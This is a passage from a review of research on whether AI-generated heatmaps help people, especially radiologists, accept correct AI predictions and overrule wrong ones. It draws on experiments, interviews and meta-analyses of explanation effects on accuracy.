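| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |

Nearly all the benefit came from the AI's prediction. The heatmap had no effect on average accuracy when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, accuracy was 3.5 points lower after the heatmap, a difference that could be due to chance. On X-rays that showed an abnormality, the heatmap lowered accuracy significantly, by four to eight points depending on which of the paper's figures one uses.

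However, students reported that the heatmap had changed their minds in 23.5% of responses, and qualified radiographers reported this in 14.3%. The students' changes seem to have done more harm than good, since their accuracy fell by 3.5 points when the AI was right and by 5.7 points when it was wrong.

There are good reasons to be cautious about these numbers. The participants saw the heatmap before the prediction, so they had to guess what it was explaining, like most of the radiologists in the mammography pilot. No group saw the prediction without a heatmap. About 43% of the participants used a mobile phone, and their unaided accuracy was close to chance for a yes-or-no question. The study still shows that a heatmap can lead people to change their answers without getting more of them right.

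### What daily users say

Radiologists who work with heatmaps every day value them more than these results suggest. For *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026) interviewed 11 radiologists in Thailand and 10 experts who develop medical AI. The radiologists had used AI for chest X-rays for four years. They considered the heatmap and the AI's confidence level the most essential things to show on screen. One said the heatmap "helps boost my confidence, because I can see what it saw".

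Several radiologists said they look at the X-ray, form a preliminary diagnosis, consult the AI and then recheck any place where it differs from their own reading. One compared this to a game of spot the difference. Some wanted a button to switch the heatmap on and off so that it would not influence their first impression. Used this way, a heatmap mostly helps radiologists check for things they have overlooked. It should lead them to follow the AI more often when it has found something real, and already having an opinion may make it easier for them to dismiss a false alarm.

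The radiologists also named recurring false alarms that they recognise immediately, including nipple shadows, heart monitor leads and bone. They can identify these errors from their location, which the heatmap shows. Experiments may underestimate heatmaps because participants in a one-hour session lack the experience of radiologists who have seen the same mistake many times.

However, people cannot report in interviews the errors they failed to notice, such as a convincing false alarm or a cancer that both the AI and the radiologist missed. The radiologist who felt more confident after seeing the heatmap may have been right to, but the radiographers' trust also rose when the map was well placed. The interviewers asked specifically about heatmaps and confidence levels, so it is less surprising that both ranked highest.

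In the interviews, one radiologist said that some doctors accept the AI's answer even when it is wrong because they are afraid to argue with it. One AI expert warned that a high confidence score does not guarantee that the heatmap marks the right place. Participants generally thought that doctors trust AI too little more often than too much. This is hard to reconcile with the mammography pilot, where wrong suggestions had a strong effect, but 71% of the radiologists in the pilot had never used such a system.

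Pesapane is more cautious in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, although he led the Milan study, which had a favourable result. He writes that a heatmap can make a wrong assessment more convincing, and that residents should treat it as a reason to look again, never as reassurance. He repeats the Milan study's advice to read the image before opening the AI's output, as the Thai radiologists say they do.

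### Evidence from routine use

The Thai radiologists each read about 31 chest X-rays a day, so far more AI errors have occurred in their hospitals than in any experiment. But the interviews include no figures on how often radiologists followed correct predictions or overruled wrong ones. The eye-tracking studies, the click records and the radiographer studies all used selected test cases, and none reports decisions from a hospital or factory where people work with heatmaps every day. In an editorial on the July 2026 mammography study, quoted by AuntMinnie, Nooshin Abbasi and Catherine Giess call for research on how radiologists and AI interact in real use.

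Computer-aided detection, an older kind of software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms, shows why such data matter. It was approved in the United States and widely used there, but Pesapane recounts that years later, studies of hundreds of thousands of women failed to find the expected benefit. He blames how people evaluated the software and how they read mammograms with it, more than the software itself. The marks were not heatmaps, and we can't tell from the overall result whether radiologists followed too many wrong marks or ignored too many right ones.

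Pesapane suggests that radiologists write one line in a log every time they overrule the AI or it overrules them. After a year, the log would show where the system fails on a department's own patients, if someone adds the final diagnoses. The department would also have to hide the heatmaps in a random share of cases to learn anything about them. It would need to follow up cases where the radiologist and the AI agreed, too, because a cancer they both missed would never enter the log.

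## What reviews and meta-analyses find across studies

The broadest evidence comes from research that combines the results of many experiments. Müller reviewed 68 studies of image heatmaps to find out when they help. Other researchers have done meta-analyses, which average effects across studies and give more weight to the more precise ones.

### How Müller counted benefits and costs

Müller searched four databases in February 2024, before Senoner and colleagues or Kayser and colleagues had published their experiments. A study qualified if a real neural network analysed images, a real method produced the heatmaps, and researchers measured how well people did a task. These criteria ruled out highlighted text, invented predictions and hand-drawn marks, including the red boxes in Müller's own experiments with chocolate moulds. Every study needed a comparison condition, but not necessarily one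 in which people saw the AI's prediction without a heatmap. Some studies only compared people's results with random guessing.

Müller set no minimum quality standard for studies, in order to cover as many situations as possible. Only about half of the studies reported a statistical analysis of people's performance. Most studies tested lay people, and just six tested experts in the subject.

Of the 68 studies, 47 compared heatmaps with a condition without explanations. Among these, 26 found a benefit, 33 found no effect and 14 found harm. The numbers add up to more than 47 because Müller counted a study under every kind of result it reported. For example, a study in which heatmaps helped overall but did harm in one condition was counted under both benefit and harm.

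Müller warns that these numbers show only that an effect occurred somewhere in a study, not how large or consistent it was. Studies that make many comparisons are also more likely to find an effect by chance. If heatmaps have no effect and researchers make ten independent comparisons, each with a 2.5% chance of showing a benefit by luck, the chance of at least one such benefit is 22%. Very small studies, on the other hand, will often miss a real benefit. So 26 benefits and 14 costs do not mean that a heatmap is about twice as likely to help as to harm.

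### Judging the AI and judging the image

The effect of heatmaps differed by task. In 37 studies people judged the AI, for example by predicting its answers or looking for biases. In 27 they judged the image, and in 4 they did both. Heatmaps mostly helped with wrong predictions when people judged the AI, and only with correct predictions when they judged the image.

Müller's explanation is that heatmaps serve a different purpose in each kind of task. People judging the AI need to notice when it is doing something wrong, and a highlighted patch in an odd place can show this. To judge an image, they need to find the right evidence in it, and a heatmap is more likely to help them find it when the AI is right.

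The evidence for the first half of the pattern is fairly consistent, although Yang and colleagues' results suggest that some of the benefit is just greater scepticism about the AI. The evidence for the second half is weaker. One of Müller's sources, the retina study by Sayres and colleagues, divided its results by whether the patient had the disease, not by whether the model was right. In the others, people used heatmaps to learn which features distinguish similar categories, such as two families of leaves, and then took a test with no AI advice to follow or overrule.

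Müller finds better support in older research on visual inspection. In those studies, correct marks helped people find targets, while wrong marks made them miss real targets and report targets that weren't there. Similarly, Nguyen and colleagues' Grad-CAM groups followed slightly more correct labels and overruled slightly fewer wrong ones.

Müller acknowledges that the boundary between the two kinds of task is blurry. In studies by Maehigashi and colleagues and by Nguyen and colleagues, participants accepted or rejected an AI's predictions, but Müller classified the first task as judging the AI and the second as judging the image. Anyone deciding whether to overrule an AI is judging both, so the pattern alone doesn't predict whether a heatmap will help.

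### Tasks, faults, methods and expertise

Heatmaps helped most consistently when people had to find a bias in a network. Müller found no convincing evidence that heatmaps generally help with classifying images, whether the images are easy or hard. Heatmaps didn't help lay people guess ages from photographs of faces, or experts recognise mines in sonar images. In the age task, people presumably knew where to look for wrinkles but not how to estimate an age from them.

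Müller concludes that a heatmap is useful when knowing where to look is most of the problem. Heatmaps should therefore help people find a small target in a large image, but Müller couldn't test this. The available studies compared people who had an AI and a heatmap with people who had no AI, so the benefit might have come from the prediction. Senoner and colleagues have since compared heatmaps plus predictions with predictions alone on such a task in their factory experiment, and the heatmaps helped, as Müller's conclusion implies they should.

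The type of fault matters for a similar reason. Heatmaps can expose a network that relies on the wrong part of an image, but they don't help people understand why it confuses two similar kinds of fox. But in at least one study, by Shen and Huang, heatmaps made people worse at predicting a network's errors when the background caused them, although a heatmap ought to reveal that fault.

The choice of heatmap method made less difference than Müller expected, though it mattered in some tasks. In one study, Grad-CAM helped people discover that a network relied on an artifact, while people who saw integrated gradients did no better than chance. In another, one method helped experienced chess players choose their moves, while two others made them play worse by highlighting too few or too many positions. But several studies found no difference between methods, and in the age-guessing task even distorted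 heatmaps did no detectable harm, which suggests that people made little use of the heatmaps. Maehigashi and colleagues found that well-placed heatmaps could even be a disadvantage, since people agreed with the AI more whether it was right or wrong.

Heatmaps can also interfere with the use of confidence scores. Müller describes a study by Cau and colleagues in which people with heatmaps agreed more often with low-confidence predictions, and less often with high-confidence ones, than people without explanations. This is the opposite of what sensible use of the AI would produce.

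Only one study in the review compared people with different levels of subject knowledge, all of them radiologists looking for bone fractures. The more expert radiologists did better with finely detailed heatmaps than with coarse ones. For the less expert, colour mattered more than detail, and ordinary heatmap colours worked better than red for "fracture" and blue for "no fracture". It remains unclear whether experts benefit more from heatmaps than novices do.

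Of the 68 studies, 25 compared heatmaps with extended versions or with other types of explanation, and heatmaps did worse in 19 of these. Müller also advises caution about this result, because researchers often design such studies to show off a new method.

### How much explanations add to accuracy

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies from 27 articles. The outcome was accuracy, with each decision scored as right or wrong. The tasks included predicting whether borrowers would repay a loan, spotting fake hotel reviews and finding rotten strawberries. The analysis includes the experiments by Bansal, Carton and Nguyen and their colleagues, and the mushroom studies from Linz, but not the factory experiment or the randomised chest X-ray experiments. Haag also excluded studies that tested the same people under several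 conditions, as reader studies do, and studies in which people predicted the AI's answers.

To compare different tasks, Haag used the standardised mean difference:

$$g \approx \frac{\text{accuracy with explanations} - \text{accuracy without}}{\text{standard deviation of people's accuracy}}$$

Every row of the table except the first compares AI support with explanations to AI support without them. Feature attribution, which includes heatmaps, shows which inputs mattered. Counterfactual explanations show what would have to change for the AI to give a different answer.

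| Comparison | Difference ($g$) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations against no AI | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Explanations against AI alone, all studies | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Studies at high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| Feature attribution | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Similar examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactual explanations | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

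A difference of 0.09 standard deviations is very small. If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of ten percentage points, explanations add 0.9 points, or about one more correct decision in every hundred. If scores are normally distributed, a randomly chosen person with explanations would do better than a randomly chosen person without them about 52.5% of the time.

An experiment would need about 1,900 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting such a difference. Most of the experiments on heatmaps had fewer than 100 per group, so a finding of "no effect" in one of them can rule out a large effect but not one of average size.

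By this measure, the experiments by Senoner and colleagues found unusually large effects. Their published intervals convert to differences in balanced accuracy of roughly 1.0 for the factory workers and 0.5 for the radiologists. Either these tasks suited heatmaps much better than most, or the estimates were high partly by chance.

Haag also rated each study's risk of bias, using a standard checklist that covers problems such as unclear randomisation and participants excluded after the experiment began. The true average effect may be even smaller than 0.09, because the studies at high risk of bias reported the largest effects. Their estimated effect was 0.28, though this figure is uncertain because there were only four such studies. Without them, the overall estimate falls to 0.07, and its interval (−0.01 to 0.15) includes zero.

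About half of the variation between the results appears to reflect real differences between studies. Most of this variation came from five unusual results. When Haag removed them, the average hardly changed (0.10) and the remaining results were fairly consistent. The analysis gives little sign that the small average hides large benefits in some tasks and large harms in others, at least for most of the tasks it covers.

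Feature attribution is the only type of explanation whose interval excludes zero, but this doesn't show that it is the best type, because the differences between the three types could easily be due to chance (p = 0.49). Its estimate of 0.11 covers heatmaps on photographs, highlighted words, and explanations of loan applications, so it is not an estimate for heatmaps alone. An earlier study by Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, combined nine articles and found no effect of explanations compared with predictions alone.

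### People and AI against the better of the two

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 370 effects from 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. On average, people with an AI did better than people alone ($g$ = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI ($g$ = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07).

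When people were better than the AI at the task, the two together outperformed either alone ($g$ = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone ($g$ = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues compare two tasks from the same research team, which used the same kind of AI support and an AI that was 73% accurate in both. People got 55% of hotel reviews right alone and 69% with the AI. On bird photographs, they got 81% right alone and 90% with the AI. Compared with the AI's own predictions, people using it therefore introduced four more errors than they corrected per hundred reviews, but corrected 17 more than they introduced per hundred photographs. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

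Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to these results. This is weaker evidence about explanations than Haag's analysis because it partly compares experiments with different tasks and participants. But it suggests that a heatmap matters less than how good the person is at the task.

### Explanations with and without feedback

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think this picture is too pessimistic. (The signal detection analysis by Berger, Analytis and colleagues is a separate paper.) They checked whether participants had a chance to learn in the 74 papers behind the 370 effects. Only ten papers included conditions with outcome feedback, where participants were told the right answer. A typical experiment lasted one session, with about 30 cases and no practice.

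The table shows how people with an AI that explained its predictions compared with the better of the two alone.

| Condition | Effects | Difference ($g$) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

In studies with explanations but no feedback, people and AI together clearly did worse than the better of the two alone. In studies with both explanations and feedback, the estimate is positive, but the true effect could be zero or slightly negative. The two estimates differ by 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. In studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

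Feedback could matter because it can teach people what a highlight means. A person who sees a heatmap highlight a hospital tag doesn't know whether this is a warning sign or a harmless quirk. After twenty cases with the right answers, they may notice whether such predictions are usually right or wrong. Chen and colleagues proved that a heatmap can't help people recognise errors unless they bring some knowledge of the task, and feedback is one way to acquire it. Berger and colleagues also examined three studies with data for each case and found that participants learned to follow a better AI only when the display gave them useful signals.

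What people learn about reading heatmaps may not hold when conditions change. In the test by Chapagai and colleagues, heatmaps that highlighted the chest were associated with slightly more errors at one hospital and fewer at another, so a radiologist who had learned at the first hospital to treat that highlighting as a warning sign would have been misled at the second. People also need accurate, prompt feedback to learn, which they often don't get in medicine.

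The comparison by Berger and colleagues cannot prove that feedback caused the better results, because none of the studies randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not. Experiments with feedback may have differed in other ways that favoured the human–AI combination. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of the same analysis, lists the papers. Only five of those with feedback also had explanations, on tasks as different as predicting reoffending and classifying images of livers.

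One of the five is the paper by Bansal and colleagues, which used an AI about as accurate as people working alone, so people and the AI together had a good chance of beating either alone. On the beer reviews, people who saw highlighted words did beat either alone, but people who saw only the prediction and its confidence did just as well. A positive result in the table therefore doesn't show that the explanations helped.

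Berger and colleagues checked whether other features of the studies could explain the pattern. When they added the characteristics that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded, the effects pointed in the same direction in all 12 models. This makes a simple alternative explanation less likely, but five papers are too few to separate the effect of feedback from the effects of other features that set those papers apart. The earlier version of the paper, from May 2026, concluded that explanations help "only" when people can learn from feedback. The version published in September says "mainly" and calls for experiments that vary feedback directly. Such an experiment would need four groups: heatmaps with feedback, heatmaps alone, feedback alone, and neither.

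### Why pooled accuracy cannot show overruling

All these meta-analyses average overall performance, so they don't show whether people overruled more of the AI's errors. In the hypothetical example by Schoeffer and colleagues, people overruled all of the AI's errors with one explanation and none with another, yet were equally accurate with both. In a meta-analysis of accuracy, the two explanations would look equally good.

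In the car-price experiment by Mishra and colleagues, written explanations raised accuracy, but their effect on agreement did not differ detectably between correct and wrong advice (p = 0.387).

Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that in fields such as radiology, it may be worth keeping people involved even if the AI is more accurate on average, provided they catch rare but very serious errors. Neither their analysis nor the one by Berger and colleagues separates heatmaps from other kinds of explanation.

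Researchers could fix part of this without new experiments. In a yes-or-no task, a study that reports accuracy, the AI's own accuracy $p$, and how often people agreed with the AI contains enough information to calculate both rates:

$$\text{follow rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy} + \text{agreement} - (1-p)}{2p}$$

$$\text{overrule rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{agreement} + (1-p)}{2(1-p)}$$

In the car experiment, people who saw only the overall prediction were right 61.8% of the time and agreed with the AI 64.9% of the time. The formulas recover the follow rate of 67.8% and the overrule rate of 43.8% from these figures and $p$ = 0.75. They require the rate of agreement with the AI, which only nine of the 68 studies in Müller's review measured.
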